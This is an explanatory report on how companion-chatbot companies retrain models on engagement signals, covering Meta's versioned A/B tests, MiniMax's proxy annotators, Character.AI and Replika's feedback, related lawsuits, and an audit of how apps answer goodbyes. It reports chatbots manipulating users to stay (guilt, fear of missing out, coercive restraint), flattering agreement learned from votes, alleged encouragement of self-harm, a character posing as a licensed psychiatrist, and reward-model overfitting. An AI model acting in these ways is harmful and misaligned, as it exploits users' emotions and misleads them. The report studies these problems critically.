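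By November 2026, Chai AI was applying reinforcement learning to a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as GPT-J. In a one-line summary, the company claimed "continuous improvement" from ten times as much computing power but did not say how it measured improvement. In a July press release, Chai AI (2026) had named users' long-term wellbeing as a goal, but it reported no measurement of that either.

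Chai therefore has every component of the loop: labels from its own users, chatbots trained by reinforcement learning, and constant selection among versions. It hasn't disclosed how often it refreshes the data its rewards are based on, which determines how soon a change in its audience would affect the next model.

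## Repeated retraining at Meta and MiniMax

Unlike Chai, Meta has published a dated account of successive models, each trained partly on conversations with earlier ones. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by March 2025. Users' conversations shaped these later versions, but paid annotators supplied most of the reward signal. MiniMax also gets its training signals from annotators, who use its apps in place of ordinary users.

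### One cycle at Meta

Each version after the launch went through roughly the same steps:

1. Meta logs users' conversations with the current version and removes those that fail privacy or safety checks.
2. Software groups similar conversations and discards near-duplicates. Meta then balances the sample. At least 10% must be opening exchanges, and no character may supply more than 3%, however popular it is.
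3. Annotators read these conversations, or chat with the characters themselves, and pick the more engaging of two responses. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses.
4. Engineers train reward models on the annotators' choices.
5. A chatbot writes several possible next responses to each sampled conversation. The one with the highest score joins the fine-tuning data if it passes a threshold.
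6. Meta fine-tunes Llama 3.1, its own 70-billion-parameter language model, on this and other data, and then applies reinforcement learning.
7. In an A/B test, a random 10% of traffic gets the new version for seven days while another 10% keeps the current one.

After release, users' conversations with the new version become the raw material for the next cycle.

The reward model in step 4 gives each response a score, r. Training adjusts the model to minimise

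−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the response the annotator chose scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model's probability for that choice is 73%. Training raises this probability across all the annotators' comparisons.

### What the A/B tests found

Meta judged each version by engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

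Breadth = average over users of (active days / days in the test)

Depth = total messages / number of users who sent any

Suppose one user sends 140 messages over all seven days, another sends 10 on a single day, and a third sends none. Breadth is (7/7 + 1/7 + 0)/3, or 38%. Depth excludes the third user, so it is (140 + 10)/2, or 75 messages.

The table shows the change in both measures for each version released after launch. The last two columns give the reward model's forecast, which becomes important with version 12.

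| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
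| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In Nie and colleagues' figures, six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, although they say seven did. Version 8 lost a little breadth, and version 12 lost depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) gained on both by more than the margin of error. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

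Some of the gains came from images. Version 9 could generate images on request, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with that version's entire improvement, a 1.7% gain in breadth. Version 10 began to send images unprompted, which they call the main driver of its gain.

If every gain had lasted and compounded, the eight versions together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. But a seven-day test can't show whether a gain lasts, and Meta attributes only part of the product's growth in engagement to the models. The tests do show that the choice of model changes what users do, which is the first condition of the feedback loop.

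### The failure of version 12

Before a release, Meta calculates a win rate, the share of test conversations in which the reward model scores the new version's response higher than the old version's. A rate of 50% predicts no improvement. Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on conversations from users (70.7%), but only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's internal testing. With real users, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%.

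Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. Reinforcement learning favours the responses that score highest, which can include responses unlike any that annotators have judged, and the score is a poor guide to those. It is unlikely that a sudden change in users' tastes caused the mismatch, though it could have, because six weeks later Meta optimised version 13 less aggressively and gained 19.4% in depth. Recovery from version 12's loss would account for only about 3 points of that gain.

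Meta then decided to keep win rates below 65%. Nie and colleagues say that later versions stayed below that limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign, although only one failure supports this. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version.

### Signs that the data moved

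Meta found that fresh conversations were better training data than old ones. It trained two copies of the same starting model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second. This is good evidence for the loop's second condition, that changes in the data shape the next model.

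It is not evidence that users had changed. A training prompt contains the whole conversation so far, including the chatbot's own messages, so a version with a new style changes the prompts even if every user behaves as before. The two sets of conversations also came from different periods, when users may have had different characters and features to choose from. Meta could separate these explanations with data from its A/B tests, in which two random groups use different versions on the same days. Any systematic difference between the groups' conversations must then come from the versions. Nie and colleagues do not report this comparison.

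Reward models also went out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on annotations up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of the comparisons from that month's interactive chats. On the October, November and December batches, agreement was close to chance, at 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3%. On comparisons from logged conversations, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56–58%.

The evidence suggests that something other than a change in annotators' tastes within a month caused the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell immediately and then stayed level, whereas a steady change in taste should have made it worse with each batch. Later reward models, trained on old and new batches together, also predicted the September choices as well as the September model had, or slightly better. If annotators had reversed their preferences, the new data should have made those older choices harder to predict.

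More likely, each batch contained kinds of conversation and response missing from earlier ones. The chatbots changed over this period, and so did some of the questions that annotators answered. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a shift in the inputs, P(x), rather than in the judgement on a given input, P(y | x). Annotators, rather than users, made the judgements, so a change in users' tastes could show up in them only indirectly.

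Emoji use shows more clearly how a habit might spread from one version to the next. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that they could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was copying the style of the conversation history, as language models tend to do. The reward model may also have favoured a gushing tone, and emoji use may have increased with it. A run with emojis removed from the histories would help distinguish the two explanations.

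If the model was copying, a style can grow without any change in the users, because one version's emojis enter its conversations and the next version trains on those conversations. Meta now removes unwanted patterns from its training prompts. It also filtered overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" out of the training data, and reports that repetitive phrases fell by 60% in live conversations. Emoji use did not rise steadily across the released versions. According to the report's appendix, 27.8% of version 1's responses contained an emoji, compared with 16.7% of version 12's, although the main text describes a spike at versions 11 and 12.

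### Where users enter Meta's loop

Meta has annotators decide what counts as a good response, whereas Chai took its reward from users' behaviour. Meta's users mainly affect which conversations the model is trained on and which version does better in an A/B test. A user's love of flattery teaches the model to flatter only if annotators also rank the flattering response higher. Meta also predicts whether users will continue or give a thumbs-up, but it uses these predictions only to help choose fine-tuning examples. It says this is partly because version 12 failed.

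Users still influence the model, even with annotators judging its responses. If more users want romance, more of the training will concern romance, although the 3% cap limits the influence of any one character. Meta also revised the annotators' questions in response to feedback from the live product. And the annotators rank responses by how engaging they seem, which partly means guessing what users will like.

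Meta's A/B tests are its closest equivalent to Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. Meta designed its reinforcement learning to score a single response to a fixed conversation, without counting anything the user does later. This tends to hide any incentive to change users. In an A/B test, by contrast, any change in users that raises their activity during the week counts in a version's favor. Meta also uses these tests to compare training methods. It switched to a new reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, which gave 1.5% more breadth than the old one. Selection therefore acts on how the model learns as well as on the finished model.

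This selection is still far weaker than in the simulated news recommender, where the outer loop acted every ten steps. Meta released eight versions in about seven months. The company appears to start each one from the original Llama model, so only the data and methods of a successful version carry over to later ones, not its parameters. It is also unclear how strictly Meta selects, since Nie and colleagues count version 12 among the deployed models despite its result.

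This selection mostly does not act on changes that take longer than a week. Suppose that version 11 slowly made people more attached to their characters. When Meta tested version 12, people in both random groups would already have used version 11, so both groups would start the test equally attached and the comparison would cancel out the effect. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, relies on a similar cancellation. This stops the tests from favouring slow changes, but it does not prevent those changes from happening.

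### Why a stable loop can still do harm

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general equation for repeated retraining. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when a company deploys that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. A company that keeps retraining on its latest data follows this rule:

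θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Each new model is the one that would have done best on the data the previous model produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model again.

Consider an invented companion app. If the chatbot never brought up romance, 30% of users' requests would be romantic. Each 10 points of romance in its responses adds another 5 points to the requests. The company trains every new version to match the share of romance in the last version's logs. If θ is now the share of romance in the responses, then

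θₜ₊₁ = 0.3 + 0.5θₜ

If the first version gives no romantic responses, the romantic share in successive versions rises to 30%, 45%, 52.5% and 56.3%, approaching 60%. At 60%, the share of romantic responses equals the share of romantic requests, so retraining no longer changes it. But half of those requests exist only because of the chatbot's behaviour. The equation is the same whether existing users developed a taste for romance or the app attracted people who already had one.

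Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if the data don't react too strongly to the model. Three quantities matter:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they can move for a given change in the model.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data pin down the best model.

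If ε < γ/β, successive models approach a single stable point. 

Each retraining leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the previous distance to that point. In the example, with squared error as the loss, this fraction is one half, so each new version closes half of the remaining gap to 60%.

If users react too strongly or abruptly to changes in the chatbot, retraining may never settle. Suppose all users want romance when the chatbot offers it less than half the time, and none do when it offers it more often. Each retraining then overcorrects, and the app alternates between offering only romance and offering none. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when the data change abruptly in response to the model.

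Nie and colleagues describe their process as "fundamentally stable and convergent" because problems that spiked in one version subsided in later ones. But stability only means that a model is the best one for the data it causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, note that data at a stable point can't be used to refute the model. In the romance example, the logs would show a perfect match between requests and responses, with no sign that requests for romance had once been at 30%.

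A stable model can even be the worst available by the company's own measure. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this with a constructed case in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a simple version, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, and the data depend on the model, with z = 0.75θ. Retraining minimizes the loss with z held fixed, which sets the next θ equal to z, so θ shrinks by a quarter each time and approaches zero. But when z's dependence on θ is included, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. Retraining misses the better models because it doesn't account for how they would change the data.

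Training can also cause harm that the loss doesn't measure. None of the metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures users' well-being, so a version could improve on all of them and still leave people worse off.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's performance into two parts. If φ is the current model and θ the new one, then

Loss(θ on D(θ)) = Loss(θ on D(φ)) + [Loss(θ on D(θ)) − Loss(θ on D(φ))]

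The first term is the new model's loss on current data, and they call reducing it *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the data shifting in response to the new model, and they call reducing that *steering*. Retraining on old logs targets only the first term. An A/B test measures the total, because people in the test group have already begun to react to the new version, so a version can win through either learning or steering.

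The theorem doesn't guarantee that Meta's loop will settle, because large neural networks don't meet its conditions on the loss. The basic framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the company deploys it. That assumption fits companion apps poorly, because people may have known a character for months.

### MiniMax's proxy users

Until mid-2024, MiniMax compared models for Talkie and Xingye mainly through A/B tests that measured user retention, session length and number of conversation turns. Long-term users often rejected a new model, even one the company considered better, because familiar characters no longer sounded like themselves. Some complained on social media or switched back to the old version.

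These users' preferences evidently depended on the model they already had. They may have grown used to its style, or people who disliked that style may have left earlier. MiniMax's account does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, testing on such users slows drift because it favours models that resemble their predecessors. MiniMax eventually built a way to run tests only on characters that users had not met before.

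MiniMax also developed an automated benchmark to speed up its work. Models play both the character and the user for 100 turns, and another model checks for errors, such as giving one character's lines to another. MiniMax says that the results correlate closely with online performance but publishes no figures for this. Its new role-play model, MiniMax-M2-her, ranks first on the benchmark, and this ranking is the only performance evidence the company gives.

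In the first of M2-her's two training stages, models again acted out both sides of conversations, while a reward model selected the best turns and another model rewrote weak passages. MiniMax noticed too many "domineering CEO" characters in its starting material, which could have made the model more aggressive in general. It now samples evenly across personalities, relationships and events rather than by popularity, so a popular genre is less likely to dominate the next model.

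The second stage learns from feedback on the live apps. MiniMax writes that users "vote with their behavior", for instance by regenerating a rushed action scene or lingering over a moving reply. However, the signals it describes come from a large team of annotators who use the apps as "proxy users". The company found that training directly on raw signals pushed models towards controversial or clickbait content, or towards bland averages. It therefore filters the annotators' data in several steps:

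1. It groups annotators by how active they are, how they interact and when they use the app, to offset the habits of any one group.
2. It estimates which signals have an effect of their own on user metrics. These include likes, dislikes, regenerations, session length and number of turns.
3. It rebalances the sample, removes outliers and adjusts for the effects it has estimated.
4. It discards examples that fail a basic quality check, even if the annotator enjoyed them, such as text that is broken but funny.

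MiniMax then applies reinforcement learning and stops when the model's responses become noticeably less varied, since overfitting often sets in by the second pass through the data. The annotators chat with the new model, and the cycle repeats.

MiniMax says that session length predicts satisfaction well, and better than the number of turns does, but it does not say how it measured satisfaction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session can be long because the chatbot is valuable or because it is hard to stop using, and the length of a paid annotator's session may also depend on the job.

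Because annotators produce these labels, ordinary users can join, leave or become attached without directly changing them. But the annotators also talk to one version of the model after another, and may come to prefer the style they encounter most. MiniMax does not say how often it replaces annotators, and comparing groups of them would not reveal a change in taste that the whole team shared.

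## What is documented about Character.AI and Replika

Character.AI and Replika are better known than Chai or Talkie, but neither has described its training in nearly as much detail as Chai, Meta or MiniMax. The public record consists mostly of short company posts, trade press and lawsuits. It shows that Replika has trained its model on users' votes, and that Character.AI has tested new models by measuring how much people used the app. Nobody outside the companies knows how strongly their training rewards engagement.

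"Optimising for engagement" can refer to three different practices. A company can train the model on feedback, which changes its parameters. It can test finished versions on live users and keep the one that performs best. Or it can leave the model unchanged and alter the app around it, for instance with notifications, paid features or a feed of characters. Any of these can raise retention, so evidence that a company uses one does not show that it uses the others.

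| Practice | Character.AI | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Documented secondhand: reinforcement learning on user feedback. Alleged: training on teenagers' data. Unknown: which signals, and how strongly they count. | Documented: fine-tuning on users' votes. Unknown: current methods. |
| Choosing versions | Documented secondhand: tests that measured time spent, sessions and retention. Unknown: how these weigh against other goals. | Documented: A/B tests that counted messages flagged as offensive. Unknown: whether retention is a target. |
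| App design | Documented: subscriptions, advertising and tools for creators. Alleged: design that puts engagement above children's wellbeing. | Documented: a plan to reward users for treating their chatbot kindly. Unknown: its effect. |

### Character.AI's training signals

Character.AI's app has let users swipe through alternative responses and rate a response with up to four stars. Swipes could be richer training data than Chai's regeneration label. If Dana, the invented stowaway, swipes past two versions of the captain's declaration and answers the third, the company learns which of three responses to the same message she continued from, which gives it two preference pairs that could be used for DPO. Her mood and the type of story can't explain the choice, because they are the same for all three responses. But she may have swiped only to see more versions.

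These buttons do not prove that the company trains on the feedback they collect. *Character.AI*, a set of third-party notes by lin-guanguo, lists star ratings and message edits as the company's learning signal, but also describes the company's technical disclosure as minimal. The company's privacy policy has allowed it to train models on users' information, but this does not show that it has done so.

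The most direct evidence concerns Kaiju, a family of language models that Character.AI built itself. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025), a summary of a company blog post, reports that the training included reinforcement learning based on user feedback. If this is right, users' reactions have changed the models' parameters. But "user feedback" could mean star ratings, swipes, reports of unsafe messages or whether people wrote back. The type of feedback matters because the different labels Chai used had very different effects on retention.

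A Character.AI job advertisement on Rise lists two relevant projects. One is to build a system for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which could come from users or paid annotators. The other is to distil models, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, "while preserving accuracy and engagements". The advertisement doesn't show that either project was completed, but the second suggests that engineers were expected to check engagement even when trying to make the model faster.

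Character.AI has since moved away from building its own models from scratch. In an August 2024 statement quoted by Willison, the company said it would use other developers' models more and put more resources into post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates the shift towards open-source models to 2025. In August 2025, the company also released software for fine-tuning very large open models such as DeepSeek-V3.

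Switching to a new base model partly resets the feedback loop, because the new model doesn't inherit the old one's parameters. Past users can still influence the new model if the company reuses their conversations, their ratings or a reward model trained on that data. It is unclear from Character.AI's public statements whether the company reused any of these.

### Tests of the new models

There is better evidence that Character.AI compares models by their effect on use. Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* reports that, in the company's tests, the new models raised time on the platform by 22%, sessions by 13% and retention among lightly engaged users by 14%. Character.AI then released one of them, PipSqueak, to millions of users.

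If the 22% and 13% increases are for the same users, sessions became about 8% longer on average (1.22/1.13 ≈ 1.08), and more than half of the extra time came from additional sessions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, more sessions are a better sign than longer ones, but users becoming more dependent on the app could produce the same figures.

If the company assigned the models at random, the retention figure means that the new models kept some casual users who would otherwise have left. That would be evidence against the idea that optimisation drives casual users away and leaves only devoted ones. Casual users would also be better represented in the next training set, unless heavy users increased their activity by even more.

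Users also rated 60% more messages as positive, with increases in labels such as "funny" and "helpful", according to Blockchain.News. The 60% figure seems to be a count of messages, so some of the rise would come from people spending more time in the app. If the number of messages grew by 22%, as time spent did, the share of messages rated positive rose by about 31%.

These results are a company's account of its own product, retold by a trade publication. Other sources support the general picture that Character.AI experiments on live users. A customer story from Statsig, which sells Character.AI its testing software, describes experimentation as central to Character.AI's development and says the company validates most releases with user feedback. AI Engineer's *Noah Shpak*, a speaker biography of the engineer who led Character.AI's data platform, mentions that his team linked academic benchmarks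 with "user-engagement experiments". Both sources are promotional, but Statsig and AI Engineer have no obvious reason to invent this practice.

Character.AI therefore has at least the outline of an outer loop. It is unknown whether PipSqueak won by changing its users or just by writing better stories.

### Replika's votes

Replika has been more explicit about training on feedback. *Creating a safe Replika experience*, an undated company blog post that must postdate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, explains that users can give each message a thumbs up or down, or flag it as offensive or meaningless. The company uses this feedback to fine-tune its language model. The company had originally trained on public web data, and the app's model had learned from more than 100 million dialogues.

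Luka's engineers had earlier described also using votes to choose among candidate responses. The app generated several, as in Chai's best-of-four method, but its ranking model chose the one that the user seemed most likely to upvote.

Replika acknowledges in a post that user votes can make the model too agreeable. People upvote responses that agree with them, and a model that learns from those votes may endorse controversial statements that a user typed out of anger or curiosity. The post also attributes the problem to the company's decision to design the model to align with the person it is talking to.

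Invented numbers show how a small bias in votes can grow. Suppose that users upvote 12% of responses that agree with them and 10% of those that gently disagree. If the app always has one of each to choose from, a ranking model that predicts these rates correctly will choose agreement every time. Fine-tuning on upvoted responses acts more slowly. If half of all responses agree with the user, about 55% of the upvoted ones do:

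(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.55

If the next model reproduces that mix, and the company repeats the process with its new responses, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.2. After ten rounds, 86% of responses would agree with the user, even if users' tastes stayed the same. Replika has not published the real rates or said how often it retrains. It also fine-tuned the model on several hundred example answers written to make it stand up for itself and reject discrimination, which would make it agree less often.

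If someone writes "I'm not good enough", Replika may agree, although the person probably wanted reassurance. The company attributes this to the model's tendency to take statements literally. This failure does not come from training on votes, which might even correct it, since few people would upvote such a response.

Replika also runs A/B tests. It tested the fine-tuning on model answers by measuring whether users marked fewer responses as offensive. More generally, it observed that users flagged fewer responses from "high-performing" models as offensive and more responses from poor ones as meaningless, but the post does not define performance. The term could refer to upvotes, retention or something else, so the tests don't show that Replika selected models for engagement.

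At one point in a session, the app asks whether the conversation makes the user feel happy, neutral or sad. This comes closer to measuring welfare than anything in Chai's experiments or Meta's list of metrics, but it covers only the user's mood at that moment, and the company describes monitoring the answers in aggregate rather than training on them. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has argued in a TED talk that AI companions should aim for human flourishing instead of engagement, but this does not show what Luka's tests rewarded.

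Replika has also changed its underlying model several times. An archived third-party page, *Replika*, reports that the app moved from OpenAI's GPT-3 to a fine-tuned version of the much smaller GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters as of February 2022. The company later planned to adopt a larger model and to let users regenerate responses, which would give it more comparisons to train on. It has published much less about how it uses feedback for the models since then.

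### Features outside the model

A notification can bring someone back to an app even if the chatbot hasn't improved. If a company introduces notifications and a new model in the same month, a before-and-after comparison will include the effect of the notifications in the model's measured effect. An A/B test avoids this if both groups get the same notifications, but the winning model might not win without them.

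According to AI Engineer, Character.AI introduced a test version of Lorebook in 2026 that lets a character's creator attach locations and backstories for the character to draw on across chats. This could give users more reason to return to a story without any training on engagement. Filters can also change an app abruptly, as happened when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023.

Replika announced plans for a feature called Relationship Bond, which would measure how people treated their chatbot, reward them for being kind and respectful, and help guide future training. Most of the changes in users that the feedback loop might cause would be side effects, but Replika intended this feature to change how people behave. Later conversations could become friendlier because individual users became kinder (within-user change) or because rude users found the feature annoying and left (composition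 change). Replika's post gives no results.

### Lawsuits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot that led him to withdraw from his family, and that it did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). In her complaint, she also accused the company of training its models on teenagers' data and using addictive design features to increase engagement.

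In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, and Character.AI declined to comment. Google had previously said it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Because the cases ended without a trial, no court decided whether the company had trained on teenagers' conversations or what its training rewarded.

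Kentucky's attorney general sued the same month, and in October 2026 he filed an unredacted version of the complaint. It alleges that Character.AI designed its products to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", and cites chats from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* notes that the circumstances behind these chats are unclear. Character.AI did not immediately respond to the unredacted filing, but has said that it prioritises users' safety.

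Transcripts alone, even if genuine, can't establish that engagement training caused the responses. A harmful message might come from another user's character description, the base model's training text, the preceding conversation, or training that rewarded provocative responses. Distinguishing these causes would require the training data and a comparison between models trained with and without the engagement signal.

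Other cases concern what chatbots claim to be. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Texas has investigated the company over mental health claims that the state's attorney general called misleading. These may be serious failures of safety or honesty, but they provide little evidence about how Character.AI chose its models.

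### The FTC's orders and Italy's fine

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It did not send orders to Luka, Chai Research or MiniMax. The FTC asked how the seven companies make money from engagement, process what users type, test for harm before and after release, and use personal information from conversations. Character.AI said it would cooperate.

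The FTC issued these orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders show what the FTC wanted to know, and are not evidence that a company trained on engagement. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

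Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked Replika from processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and announced a €5 million fine against Luka in 2025. It found that, at the time of the block, Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for its data processing and had no way to verify users' ages. Replika's post describes an age gate that blocks under-18s and asks users to re-enter their birthday if they mention being younger, but the Garante judged that the age checks introduced after the block were still deficient.

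These findings concern privacy and children's access, and do not establish that Replika optimised for engagement. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trains the language model behind the service. That investigation is more relevant to the feedback loop because it covers the training data and how it is protected.

### What happens to Character.AI's data and models

Character.AI's bankruptcy sale led to a legal dispute over control of users' conversations. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions on the handling of user data, none of which appeared in the 48-page sale form. Engadget later reported that 42 attorneys general were trying to block the auction.

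Character.AI replied that it was not selling user data "to a data buyer", because the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, would continue to run the platform. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The company scheduled a court hearing for 7 and 8 December and expected to complete the sale around the end of the month (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

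Excluding under-18s' accounts and data from the sale would change what the buyer could train on. But if Character.AI trained any of the models being sold on teenagers' data, as Garcia alleged, excluding that data would not remove its influence from the models' parameters.

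## Chatbot behaviours that engagement rewards

Training on replies favours responses that people find hard to leave unanswered. Training on return visits favours responses that leave people wanting another conversation. Suppose Dana, the invented stowaway, tells the captain that she has to go to bed. The chatbot could respond in any of these ways:

| Behaviour | The captain's response | Likely effect on Dana |
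|---|---|---|
| Flattery | He calls her the bravest soul on the ship | Pleases her, but needs no answer |
| Affection | He says he will be thinking of her | May earn a heart, and a visit tomorrow |
| Open question | He asks what she will do when they reach port | Invites an answer tonight |
| Cliffhanger | He says he knew her father, and stops there | Invites an answer tonight, or a visit tomorrow to hear the rest |
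| Resisting the goodbye | He blocks the cabin door | Makes her answer in order to leave, and may put her off coming back |

A response can score well on one training signal and badly on another. For example, an open question should score well if the company counts replies but badly if it counts thumbs-ups, because users tend to withhold a thumbs-up until they get a concrete answer.

Reasoning about incentives can suggest which behaviours engagement rewards, but three claims need separate evidence: that a behaviour occurs in an app, that it raises engagement, and that training on engagement produced it. Researchers have found companion apps resisting goodbyes, and have shown in experiments that this prolongs conversations. Most of the evidence about training comes from general assistants and simulations.

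### Goodbyes in six apps

A goodbye is a useful test case because the user has just told the chatbot they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched conversation logs for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl", and found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share passed 50% in the longest conversations, though some of that increase occurs simply because longer conversations contain more text to match.

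The researchers then audited six apps. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate the user for four exchanges, then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's response. They collected 200 responses from each app, and two of the researchers sorted the responses into six tactics.

Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 responses (37.4%) used at least one tactic. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none, and including it would lower the overall figure to 31%.

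| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of the 374 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Acts as if the user needs its permission to leave | 13.4% |
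| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses used several tactics.

The word "manipulation" fits some of the six tactics better than others. The most common is a remark like "Leaving already?", which is a normal thing to say to someone who goes after four exchanges. The audit did not compare the chatbots' responses with how people respond to a goodbye. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, and users may have written some of these to be possessive. A chatbot playing a jealous vampire, for example, would be in character if it objected to the user leaving.

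### What people did after saying goodbye

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five tactics, chosen at random and worded as in the audit. Participants could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

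In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these responses and rated how much it would make them consider leaving the app. The last column gives their average ratings.

| Response to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Time spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
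| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was also the mildest, in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before the user went. This tactic is the source of the paper's headline claim that these tactics raise engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The tactic added about three messages of five words each, and 82 seconds.

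Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been easier to detain than people with their own reason to leave. But the tactic did not need a long relationship to work. In a repeat study with 1,160 people, "one more thing" was as effective after five minutes of chat as after 15.

### Curiosity and anger

Participants also rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's response had made them feel, and how much they expected to enjoy chatting more. A mediation analysis used these ratings to estimate how much of a message's effect came from each feeling. Curiosity helped explain why "one more thing" kept people talking. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests the replies were short and irritated. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects.

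Guilt might matter more to someone who has known a character for months. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty and ashamed about abandoning their companion when they deleted or neglected an account.

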